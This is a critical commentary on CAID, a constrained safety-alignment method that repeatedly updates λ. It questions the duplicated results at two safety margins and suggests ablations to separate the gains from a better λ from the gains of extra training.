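Zhang and colleagues, who published the method at NeurIPS 2025, tested CAID on PKU-SafeRLHF with a range of safety margins. At each margin, they compared the helpfulness and safety of a model trained over several rounds with those of a one-shot model, whose λ stays fixed. They present the experiments as support for repeated updates.

The results are less clear at the margins b = 3 and b = 4, where the printed helpfulness and safety figures for the repeated method are identical. If the safety score is correct for both, at least one model is at least half a point from its target, because the targets are one point apart. A model that meets the larger margin also satisfies the smaller one, but for the smaller margin it is safer than necessary and has probably given up some helpfulness. The duplicated figures could also be a printing error. Either way, these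 two rows are weak evidence that repeated updates track the requested margin precisely.

One-shot training was fairly accurate in the MoCAN experiments, so repeated updates have limited room to improve results with similar models and margins. They should help more when the network is further from the ideal policy, or when the margin is too large for reference samples to give a good estimate of λ.

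CAID took about six hours, 150 minutes (roughly 70%) longer than one-shot training. A developer who trained once, measured the error and retrained with a corrected λ would need about seven hours. CAID's shorter time suggests that each of its rounds did less training than the one-shot method.

CAID also trains for longer than the one-shot method, so its models may improve through additional optimization as well as through a better λ. Training a new model once at CAID's final λ would help separate the two effects. If it matched the CAID model, the better λ would explain the improvement. If it did worse, the extra training or the path through earlier values of λ would matter too. Extending one-shot training to six hours at its original λ would show how much the extra training helps on its own.
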